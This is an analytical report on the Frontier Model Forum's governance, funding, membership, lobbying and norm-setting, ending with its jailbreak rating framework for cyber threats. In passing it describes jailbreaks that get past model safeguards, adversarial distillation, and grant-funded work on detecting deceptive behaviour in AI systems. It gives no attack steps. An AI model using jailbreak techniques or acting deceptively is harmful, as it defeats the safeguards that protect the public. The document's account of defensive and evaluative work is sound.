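# Independence and credibility of the Frontier Model Forum as an industry norm-setter

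## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and why does its independence matter?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes documents on how developers should test their systems for dangerous abilities, restrict misuse and prevent theft. It deals mainly with severe risks to public safety, such as a system that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The Forum's members fund and oversee it, and its documents concern their own conduct. This arrangement matters more because governments have left open much of the technical detail of what a careful AI developer must do, and the Forum's documents may fill that gap.

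### Founding and membership

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary promises at the White House, set out in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. Four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, on 26 July. The research organisation GovAI, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing and that it was unclear whether they would join. The seven companies meant their White House promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The four founders set no such term for the Forum in their joint announcement, which Google posted as *Frontier Model Forum*.

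The Forum announced Chris Meserole as its first executive director on 25 October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, he came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed work on AI and emerging technology. On the same day, the founders announced a research fund of more than $10 million and released a first working paper, on "red teaming", which they defined as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

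Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that both had to show they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development process. No company has joined since, and the Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six firms, which do not include Inflection.

### What the Forum does

The founders began with four objectives, but the fourth, supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection, was soon dropped. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. In 2024, the second mandate on that page included the phrase "independent research and science", but the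 word "independent" has since been removed. This may only be an editing change, since the Forum's grants still go to outside groups.

Most of what outsiders see of the Frontier Model Forum comes from its work on best practices. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects ranging from measuring training compute to the security of AI agents. The Forum has supported standards mostly by commenting on other people's drafts, including two from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal agency for measurement and standards. In November 2026, it proposed a scale for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is accepting comments on the proposal, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework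 for Frontier Cyber Threats*, until 21 December.

The Forum pursues its scientific mandate largely through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million and records two rounds of grants, with $4 million going to 12 recipients in the first and more than $5.2 million to 11 in the second. SecureBio used its grant to build a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, first ran the fund. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

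The member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum sets norms only through its work on best practices, but grants and shared reports of attacks should in principle give its staff better material for writing those practices.

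### Frontier models and frontier AI frameworks

What counts as a "frontier" model changes over time. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would include only a new record-holder. For membership, the Forum now uses a looser definition that covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 would therefore be compared only with models already in wide deployment in December 2025. Several companies can qualify at once, including some whose models trail the current leader. The Forum made the definition broad to include more organisations able to contribute to its work.

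Legislators have preferred fixed thresholds. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining frontier model* that EU law sets its threshold at 10^25 computing operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. These thresholds stay the same as models grow, whereas the Forum's definition changes with the field, so a given law may not cover the same models that the Forum calls frontier.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Such frameworks became a general expectation in May 2024. Benjamin's *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments* reported that 16 companies, including all six members of the Forum, agreed at a summit in Seoul to develop and publish them. In a typical framework, the developer names the severe harms it is worried about and sets a threshold for each, defined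 as a level of capability at which a model could contribute seriously to the harm. It then tests its models and promises to apply stronger safeguards to any that reach a threshold. It may delay release until those safeguards are in place. In biology, for instance, reaching the threshold may call for further assessment, tighter safeguards or both.

Each company writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, and the Forum supplies guidance on how to do it. Its technical reports cover the steps one by one (risks and thresholds, capability tests, safeguards, and third-party assessment), and a further report covers cyber risks. The Forum calls frameworks "a new risk management instrument" and credits itself with a key role in pioneering them. Frameworks are indeed new, and when the Forum began, it had no long-settled professional practice to write down.

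### A business league

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues, chambers of commerce and professional football leagues. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. It must work to improve business conditions in one or more lines of business, and it may not pay out its earnings to private owners. It must also receive meaningful support from its members, according to the IRS's *Exemption requirements*. Trade associations belong to this class, so Confino (2023) was right to call the Forum a "trade organization" in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* on the day it launched, although the founders preferred "industry body". Professional associations have the same status, so the form alone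 is not evidence that an association's publications are bad.

The Forum is a non-profit business league, not a charity, which would fall under section 501(c)(3). According to the IRS, a charity may not operate for the benefit of private interests. It also faces limits on lobbying, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxes. A business league serves a shared private interest and may lobby freely on matters relevant to its purpose. The Forum says that it does not lobby and that its work provides public benefits, but its tax category would allow the Forum and its members to choose otherwise.

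The Forum is also not a regulator. A regulator has state powers to inspect a company and act against it for breaking the law, whether or not the company agrees. The Forum has no such powers. Its members can agree to follow a norm, and it can refuse to admit a company, but it cannot fine an AI developer or order one to withdraw a model.

Like the Forum, standards organisations are often private and funded by industry, but their procedures set them apart. A US statute of 2004, which the legal scholar Contreras (2019) cites, defines a standards development organisation as one that makes voluntary consensus standards using procedures that incorporate "openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus". Roughly, this means that affected parties can take part, no one interest dominates, the organisation follows known rules, a party that loses a decision can appeal,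 and the result needs broad agreement. The American National Standards Institute accredits standards developers in the United States. Its traditional criterion for balance is that no single category of interest may make up more than one third of the group that decides on a safety-related standard (ANSI, 2021). On a committee of twelve, AI developers would hold at most four seats. The Forum's operating board, by contrast, consists of representatives of its member firms.

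Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, observes that these procedural terms have no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply them in different ways. The Forum says it supports the development of standards and informs standards bodies, which suggests that it sees setting formal standards as the job of other organisations.

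### Norms, good practice, independence and credibility

A *norm* is a published statement of what a careful developer does or should do, whether or not anyone enforces it. The Forum's best practices are norms in this sense.

*Good practice* is a stronger term, with two meanings in safety regulation. Britain's national regulator of workplace safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses it for standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law, according to its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*. Australia's offshore energy regulator uses it more loosely, for any well-defined and established practice that an industrial sector has adopted, according to the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary. An industry can create good practice by itself in the Australian sense but needs outside acceptance in the British sense, which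 is the one that matters for the Forum. Good practice here therefore means a norm that regulators, courts or auditors accept as a measure of adequate care.

A norm that outsiders accept may still have begun inside the industry. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* allows inspectors to look for good practice in official codes and guidance, recognised standards, and industry practice, so what companies already do can become what an inspector expects of them. (The HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.)

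*Independence* is a norm-setter's ability to adopt norms that its funders would rather not have. *Credibility* is the degree to which outsiders have good reason to rely on its norms without checking them. A norm-setter can have one without the other. Suppose a body controlled entirely by AI companies publishes a norm that only employees who need them for their jobs should have access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies made a similar promise at the White House in 2023, when they agreed to treat such weights as core intellectual property. Theft of the weights harms the developer as well as the public, so developers have their own reasons to want a sound norm, and outsiders can rely on it fairly safely.

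Independence does not make a norm specific enough to use. Suppose a panel of professors with a permanent endowment and no obligations to the industry publishes the norm that developers should make sure their models are safe before release. Nobody could object to this norm, but it would be unusable because it includes no test for whether a developer has complied.

Independence matters most when a norm would require the funders to give up something they want to keep, such as the early release of a profitable model. Outsiders can't then rely on shared interest for reassurance, so they need another reason to believe that the Forum would have published a stricter norm if the evidence had warranted one.

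### When developers' norms become the measure

Judging whether an AI developer took adequate care requires a standard to compare it with. The promises AI companies made in 2023 offered little help. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the companies had promised to test their models without specifying any common tests or benchmarks. Legislators have acted since, but they have not always set the missing standards themselves. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe their use of "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase that leaves much of the substance to the industry. Public oversight of shared standards has also been hard to arrange. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies were planning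 a second industry body without government oversight, after an earlier plan for federal oversight had stalled.

Where no public authority has specified adequate safeguards, the obvious way to judge a company's safeguards is to compare them with what other developers do and recommend, much of which the Forum has put in writing. A company accused of carelessness could then point to a norm that it helped write and paid to have published. The norm might still be good, since developers know the most about how their systems behave and which safeguards work. But outsiders mostly lack that knowledge, so they would struggle to notice if the companies had set the standard too low.

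## Who governs, pays for and may join the Forum?

Six companies appoint the Forum's board and pay its running costs. If its staff published a norm that all six disliked, they would be going against the companies that oversee the Forum and provide its only regular income.

### The operating board

Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and an operating board of company representatives oversees him. Each voting member may appoint one director. There is a single class of voting members, so Anthropic has the same right as Google. The board needs nobody else's approval for its decisions. These rules appear in the Forum's Form 990 for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq has republished. Form 990 is the annual return that tax-exempt organisations in the United States file with the IRS and must make public.

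In its annual report for 2024-2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed six board members:

| Company | Board member | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
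| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six (Sellitto, Larter, Zvyagina and Baker) have jobs in policy or public affairs. Crampton's job is closer to internal compliance, and Foster's title shows her field but not what she does in it. Judging by their titles, none of the six works in safety research.

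Trade associations normally have boards like this, and the companies can send their engineers and biologists to the working groups. But policy staff spend much of their time working out how regulators will use a company's words. A safety researcher on the board might want a norm to include an exact test and a deadline, because vague norms are hard to follow, while a policy director has more reason to worry that the exact version will be written into a statute. No public evidence shows that directors have weakened a document for this reason, but the choice of directors makes it more likely that someone will object to exact wording.

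The directors probably do little of the drafting. The tax return lists each company director as working one hour a week for the Forum, compared with 40 for Meserole. An hour a week is enough to settle a budget or comment on a strategy, but writing a technical report takes far longer.

The same return counts four of the Forum's five voting directors as "independent". The IRS test mainly concerns whether a director takes pay from, or does business with, the organisation filing the return. The four company representatives passed because the Forum paid them nothing. The fifth director, evidently Meserole, failed because he drew a salary from the Forum. He was also the only one of the five who did not work for a funder, so the labels are reversed as a guide to independence from the funders. He is not on the later list of board members.

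Every Forum director must sign its conflict-of-interest policy each year, and certain people must also disclose financial interests and family ties that could create a conflict. The policy would help if a director's brother wanted to sell software to the Forum. But the companies appoint directors to represent them, so the policy is much less useful against the conflict that matters for norms, in which a director's employer would profit from a loose norm.

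In that first return, the Forum also reported that it had no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts. Both gaps are unremarkable in a body that had just hired its first staff, and the Forum may have closed them since. But a whistleblower policy would be worth having, because without one, an employee who thought a company had pressured colleagues to soften a report would have no formal protection for saying so.

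### The Advisory Board

The founders originally planned to give outsiders a place in the Forum's governance. When the founders announced Meserole's appointment in October 2023, the Forum promised to establish an Advisory Board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. The board would have "a range of perspectives and expertise". Reuters (2023) reported the plan the same day.

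Three years later, there is no sign that the Forum ever set up the Advisory Board. The annual report lists only the operating board. The September 2026 version of the mission page names only Meserole as leading the Forum and only the operating board as overseeing it. The Forum's news list, which goes back to the launch, includes new members, grants and the Forum's entry into a government consortium, but doesn't mention setting up an Advisory Board or dropping the idea.

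Members of an Advisory Board could have asked why the Forum was working on one subject and avoiding another, and a well-known scientist who got a poor answer could have resigned in public. The Forum still would not have been independent, because the six companies would have held all the votes.

The Forum consults outsiders in other ways. External biosafety experts attend its bi-monthly working group on AI and biology, and anyone may comment on its proposed jailbreak scale, but the Forum will review those comments "in consultation with our members". Outsiders consulted on one topic also have little chance to notice which norms the Forum has chosen not to write.

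### Income and spending

The Forum is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its annual report. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 lists $2,000,000 in membership dues and $1,096 in other revenue. The $2 million in the two documents is probably the same money, although the Forum calls that year "FY 2023" in the return.

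Neither document gives the fee per member, but $500,000 a year would fit the figures. Four founders paying that much would produce $2 million, and six members would produce $3 million. The Forum was also still owed $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which would be one unpaid fee. This is only an inference, because the Forum could charge its members different amounts. If the annual report's two years fall later than the tax return's, six members may also have shared the $2 million.

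The Forum spent $1,026,420 in its first year, about half of its revenue. Salaries and benefits came to $401,888, including $288,172 in officers' pay. Meserole is the only officer with any pay listed on the return. Legal fees were $202,278, about a fifth of all spending, and advertising was $165,105. The return does not explain the legal fees, but high fees are unsurprising for a new association of direct competitors, which has to write its own constitution and take advice on antitrust law.

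Meserole started in October 2023, and the Forum hired its first employee under him in March 2024. That year it published two issue briefs, one on red teaming and one on measuring the computation used to train a model. One or two employees could hardly have supplied all the expertise for both, so much of it must have come from the member firms. The Forum has more money now, but $3 million would not pay for a research staff that could check the companies' technical claims across biology, cyberattacks and model security.

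The charts in the annual report divide spending into programmes, administration and development. Programmes made up 55% of spending in one of the two years and 61% in the other, administration 42% and 35%, and development 3% and 4%. Non-profits usually use "development" to mean fundraising, and the Forum's tax return uses it for membership fees and applications. If either programme share applies to the first year's spending, the Forum spent roughly $600,000 on programmes that year. An administrative share above a third would look high in an established body, but a new one has to pay for lawyers, accountants and an office before it has many programmes to spread the cost over.

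### Depending on six payers

Assuming all six members pay the same fee, losing one would cut the Forum's $3 million revenue by $500,000, which is more than it spent on staff in its first year. A professional society with the same revenue and 6,000 members would lose only $500 when a member resigned.

The Forum's director has to take each payer more seriously. He can work out which documents would annoy which company, so a company can affect what he proposes without making a threat. This pressure should be weakest when the companies disagree, because a norm that one firm dislikes may suit the other five. It should be strongest when all six would rather not have the norm, since the Forum has no other payer, and that is also when outsiders most need the Forum to be independent.

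New members must promise to fund the Forum for at least three years, which makes a sudden exit less likely. If that term runs from the date of joining, Amazon and Meta are committed until May 2027. If the founders accepted the same term at the launch, theirs ended in July 2026. The Forum also had net assets of $974,676 in mid-2024, enough to replace one missing fee for nearly two years. But only $403,356 of that was in cash and savings, which would have covered less than five months of its spending at the time.

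The companies would also gain very little by leaving. A fee of $500,000 is trivial for any of them, and a firm that left a safety organisation would have to explain why to journalists and legislators. A member would therefore probably stay through ordinary disputes and leave only over something it cared about a great deal, such as a norm that would delay its main product.

A rival organisation could make it easier for members to leave the Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would follow the model of FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. None of the three is reported to be planning to leave the Forum. If all three moved their money to the new body, the Forum would lose half its income, assuming members pay equal fees.

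More money from elsewhere, such as a large endowment, could pay the staff's salaries, but it would solve only part of the problem. The Forum would still depend on the companies for engineers' time, test results and information that only they have about attacks.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, at about $12 million, is four times the Forum's annual revenue. The four founding companies contributed to it, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta are not among the named supporters, and the annual report does not show how much each donor gave.

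The 12 grants in the first round averaged about $333,000 and paid for work on tests of biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The 11 grants in the second round, awarded in November 2025, averaged about $473,000 and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds leave at most $2.8 million, which the Forum plans to spend on narrowly scoped projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research.

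At first, the Meridian Institute administered the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. In April 2024, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator", and an early version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently". By August 2026, the Forum had revised the page to say that it had managed the fund directly since Meridian announced that it was closing. The page still describes the research itself as independent.

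The change brought funders and grantees closer together. A laboratory that has used its grant to build a test for dangerous skills in virology will probably run the test on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and some of the results may embarrass them. For a second grant, it would once have applied to Meridian, which had no models to sell. Now it would apply to the Forum, whose board includes representatives of all three companies. Even if the Forum's staff judged the application fairly, the laboratory might worry about its chances and word its results more gently.

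The companies do not seem to have sought this change, since it followed Meridian's decision to close. The second round was also partly under way by then. The AI Safety Fund said in its notice of the transfer that the Forum would announce the outcome of "the recent grant cycle", so Meridian may have handled some of the selection. There is no evidence that a company has interfered with a grant. SecureBio's virology test is available to regulators and academic researchers as well as to the companies, as one would hope of independent work.

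Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written roughly 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone misuse bacteria. When the annual report came out, the prompts were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Such reviews are sensible, but they also determine what the public sees, and the report does not identify the reviewers. An outside administrator would be especially useful at the review stage.

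The transfer notice presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. It is one for some projects, because the Forum's staff are well placed to know which tests the developers lack and can perhaps help researchers get access to models. But it is a disadvantage in choosing studies that might find fault with those developers. The fund must now manage both kinds of project through an organisation the companies oversee.

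### The conditions of membership

A company must meet three conditions to join the Forum. First, it must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have a record of taking safety seriously. To show this, it must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Its internal safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Third, it must commit to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to help fund the Forum for at least three years.

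The second condition would exclude a company whose safety team could only give advice after the release date had been fixed. But applicants can give fairly general evidence, because the Forum sets no minimum number of evaluations and does not require that a review has ever delayed a model. The membership page does not name who judges an application or mention any appeal. Because the operating board oversees the Forum, the existing members presumably make the final decision on whether a competitor may join.

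Anthropic's Mythos, whose technical documentation came out in April 2026, illustrates the first condition. The Forum's definition requires it to outperform every model that had been in wide deployment since April 2025 or earlier. Meserole's written testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), put the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, at roughly 60% in early 2025. Mythos scored 93%. It was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skills. Even if the best older model had gained several points by April 2025, Mythos would pass easily. The 12-month rule applies only to the models used for comparison, so a developer can qualify with a model that it has not widely released.

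SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member but would probably pass too. Its model would have to beat those already in wide use in August 2025. Banks (2026), who writes the newsletter *The Signal*, judged that the company had drawn level with OpenAI by August 2026. If so, its model would pass comfortably, because leading models improved so much over that year.

More generally, if models improve steadily and companies release them promptly, a developer will qualify whenever it trails the leader by less than 12 months. Asked about China at the June hearing, Meserole estimated that leading foreign models used to arrive 12 to 18 months after their American equivalents and now arrive after about four to six, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. On those figures, a leading foreign developer that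 would once have failed the Forum's test or barely passed now passes with at least six months to spare.

### Who is in and who is out

In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole still counted all six companies, including Meta, as members. The only reason to doubt that this is still true is that the Forum's November announcement of its jailbreak scale included approving quotations from executives at five of the companies but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, because Meta may have contributed little to the project or declined to provide a quotation, and the Forum has not announced a departure.

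The absence of other companies is harder to explain. There is no public sign that SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere or any Chinese developer has applied, or that the Forum has rejected any of them, so the reasons have to be inferred from the membership conditions and what the companies have done elsewhere.

SpaceXAI does not seem to be outside the Forum for lack of ability. In 2023, Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted that Meta and Elon Musk's new company were both absent from the launch. Meta joined ten months later, but Musk's company never did. It may doubt that it would meet the safety condition, or it may not want to join. It does not object to industry safety bodies in general. According to Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, it was one of about 35 partners that launched an alliance for open AI security tools in July 2026. Microsoft belongs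 to both the alliance and the Forum. When Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, the Forum could still describe itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models, but a developer that stays out today can join other industry bodies.

Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, may not meet the capability condition. They would need a model more capable than any in wide use a year earlier, and neither company is usually counted among the leaders. If the fee is $500,000 a year, joining would also commit them to paying $1.5 million over three years, which could be a greater burden for them than for Google.

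Chinese developers are in practice excluded from the Forum, mostly for political and legal reasons. The membership conditions don't mention nationality, and by Meserole's estimate the best Chinese companies should pass the capability test. But members exchange information about weaknesses in their models, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law. He also told the subcommittee that foreign actors were copying the abilities of American models. It is hard to imagine the Forum admitting a Chinese company to discussions of how to stop the copying, and a Chinese company might not want to join them.

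The Forum's six members all have safety reviews already, so they can agree on more demanding practices than a larger group that included developers without such reviews. But the agreement covers only those six, so an "industry consensus" described in a Forum document does not include SpaceXAI or any developer outside the United States, although some of their models may be just as dangerous as the members'.

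### Does the Forum lobby?

The Frontier Model Forum says on its mission page that it "does not engage in lobbying", and Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying. This seems to be true in the narrow legal sense. The IRS asks business leagues about lobbying because companies may not deduct the part of their dues that pays for it. On its first tax return, the Forum reported spending no more than $2,000 on lobbying, an answer that also covers organisations that spent nothing.

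The Forum has mostly dealt with government in ways that US law does not treat as lobbying. It has published five comments to federal agencies and one piece of congressional testimony. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main federal lobbying law, exempts testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to an agency's published request for comment. Four of the comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology or its AI centre and covered technical matters, such as how to test models and secure AI agents.

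The remaining comment, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), went to the White House science office, which was preparing a national plan for AI. Meserole recalled at the hearing that the Forum used it to argue that the government needed its own experts in testing AI. This is advice about public policy, but a company would be unlikely to pay a lobbyist to give it, because such experts could find problems in the members' models.

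Meserole went further in his June 2026 testimony. He opened by promising to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, which would favour the Forum's own channel. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust law. In the session that Hendrix transcribed, he explained that the Forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify "adversarial distillation", and that its members had not discussed how to counter it.

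Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one against the wishes of its developer. Meserole presented it as a security threat, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also threatens the Forum's members commercially, because competitors can use it to catch up cheaply. A company could want action against distillation for either reason.

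The members had been campaigning on the issue for months. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee about competition with China, in a letter that Meserole, the Forum's director, cites in a footnote on distillation. Google published a report on the subject the same day. On 23 February, Anthropic published its own account and the Forum released an issue brief on adversarial distillation. In June, Meserole told Congress that any serious effort to protect critical infrastructure must address the problem. The threat may be as serious as he believes, but someone outside the industry would find it hard to distinguish this sequence from a lobbying campaign in which the Forum supplied the technical paper and the expert witness.

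Meserole was more restrained on other subjects. When a congressman asked whether the country needed a strategy for models that anyone can download, he replied that the Forum works on safety and security and that he could not speak to model development. Another congressman asked whether government checks on new models should be compulsory, which was probably the most important question of the day for the Forum's members. Meserole offered no opinion and spoke only about the need for testing expertise, praising the federal centre that has it.

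The members can answer such questions without him. Several of the Forum's directors run policy or public affairs for their employers, and the companies can approach Congress directly. At the June hearing, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, testified for the company. She asked for federal cybersecurity grants and for AI regulation that would also support American leadership.

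## How does the Forum decide what counts as best practice?

The Forum writes its best practices mainly by bringing together experts from its member firms, sometimes with outsiders, and asking how they test and protect their models. It then drafts a document and reviews it before publication. The Forum has described these steps in general terms but has not explained who has the final say or what happens when member firms disagree.

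### From workstream to publication

The Forum divides this work into four workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, the security of the AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks. Its August 2024 update also listed a workstream on safety evaluations. The Forum seems to have merged that one into the frameworks workstream, as its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page now includes the briefs on evaluations.

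Expert groups do the early work. By August 2024, the Forum had an "internal standing group" of biosafety experts, presumably from the member firms, and had begun holding workshops with biosecurity researchers from universities, companies and government. It was assembling a similar internal group for cyber risks. For security, the Forum mentioned only experts from its member firms. Its series on evaluations drew on workshops and interviews with people inside and outside the companies.

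Outsiders' role has been clearest in biology. The bi-monthly biology group helped inform three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025: a classification of safety tests, a scheme for deciding which test results to publish, and a threshold for dangerous capability. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) drew on discussions among member firms "and the wider biosafety community". But in its annual report, the Forum described the scheme for publishing test results as reflecting preliminary thinking across the member firms. The public has an interest in how much companies disclose, so outsiders' views would have been especially useful here.

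The Forum usually starts with an issue brief and may follow it with a longer technical report. It published a brief on the components of frameworks in November 2024, another on thresholds in February 2025, and a technical report on risks and thresholds that June. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) later applied the same approach to cyber risks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, all cyber material goes through "rigorous expert review and careful deliberation" before publication, because a careless publication could help attackers. The Forum also promises "careful review" on its frameworks page. Neither page identifies the reviewers or explains whether the operating board has to approve the final text.

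In the Frontier Model Forum's documents, "best practice" often means current practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) offers "a snapshot of current practices", covering the main techniques that developers use or are developing. The Forum meant its 2024 security brief to give a baseline understanding of how firms currently approach security. The Forum has not published a general test that a practice must pass to count as best, such as evidence that the practice has stopped an attack or identified a dangerous model. Little evidence of that kind exists in such a young field, and outsiders benefit from knowing what developers do. But readers may take "best practice" to mean that the Forum compared several practices and chose the one that worked best.

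The Forum admits that much of this is provisional. Of the 18 issue briefs it had published by the end of July 2026, eight have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Its publications list then included no second edition of any brief, although some of the technical reports return to the same subjects. The Forum has updated its advice mainly by writing new documents, so companies that want to follow it must work out for themselves which parts of the older documents still apply.

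### What the Forum has not disclosed

When the founders launched the Forum, they promised to establish "a charter, governance and funding", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. No charter or bylaws appear to be public. In a footnote to his June 2026 testimony, Meserole referred Congress to the governance section of the Forum's website for its "governance structure and policies". The Forum does not explain in that section how its board votes.

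Other industry groups publish more. AECC (2025), a consortium working on computing for connected cars, publishes bylaws that set out three classes of membership and give each voting member one vote. MEF (2024), an association for the network industry and a 501(c)(6) business league like the Forum, also publishes its bylaws. Unlike these groups, the Forum deals with dangers as serious as biological weapons, so it may have good reasons to keep some technical discussions private, but those reasons don't seem to apply to its voting rules.

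The voting rule could greatly affect the norms. Suppose the Forum wanted to recommend a minimum period of safety testing before a release, and the six companies would accept at most 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days. If every company had to agree, the norm would be 5 days. If four votes were enough, it could be 15 days, because four companies would accept at least that much. These numbers are invented, but an outsider reading a mild norm can't tell whether most of the experts thought it was adequate or one company refused to go further.

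It is unclear whether the board votes on documents. The directors might approve every brief, or approve only the year's programme and leave the texts to Meserole and his staff. A member might have a formal veto, or the staff might drop any sentence a member strongly objects to, which would have much the same effect.

The Forum also doesn't publish a record of dissent. Its annual report credits the biosafety brief with highlighting an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold. That could mean all six companies agreed, or that most did and the others went along with it. Regulators would know where to look harder if the Forum noted that one company had wanted a stricter threshold. But such a note might embarrass the other five, and companies might be less frank in meetings if they expected the Forum to report their disagreements. The Forum could reduce this problem by publishing the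 objections without naming the companies.

The Forum generally doesn't name the outside experts it consults. Some biosecurity researchers may prefer not to be named, and the Forum should respect that. But without names, readers can't check whether the experts also work as consultants for the member firms, or ask them whether the final document reflected their advice. The Forum also has no published procedure for experts to appeal if they believe it ignored a serious objection.

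### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026, the Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats, whose drafting process is more visible than that of most Forum documents. The framework is a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak would be if attackers used it for cyberattacks. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker a serious new ability. The Forum argues that without a common rating, companies will struggle to compare findings and may fix minor problems before serious ones.

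Anthropic had published a similar scale four months earlier. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that the company had released it as a draft while putting its Fable 5 model back into service worldwide. Anthropic had worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted cybersecurity teams, and it invited criticism from academia, industry, civil society and government. Its four scoring categories match the Forum's almost exactly:

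| Forum's category | Category in Anthropic's draft | What Anthropic's draft measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many different tasks or targets it works on |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it in a working attack |
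| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it |

The Forum's announcement does not mention Anthropic's draft, but the match is probably too close to be a coincidence. Either the Forum adapted the draft or both came from the same discussions among the companies. A member can properly supply a first draft, especially one it has already made public, but the match suggests that a norm can begin inside one company and become a shared document within a few months.

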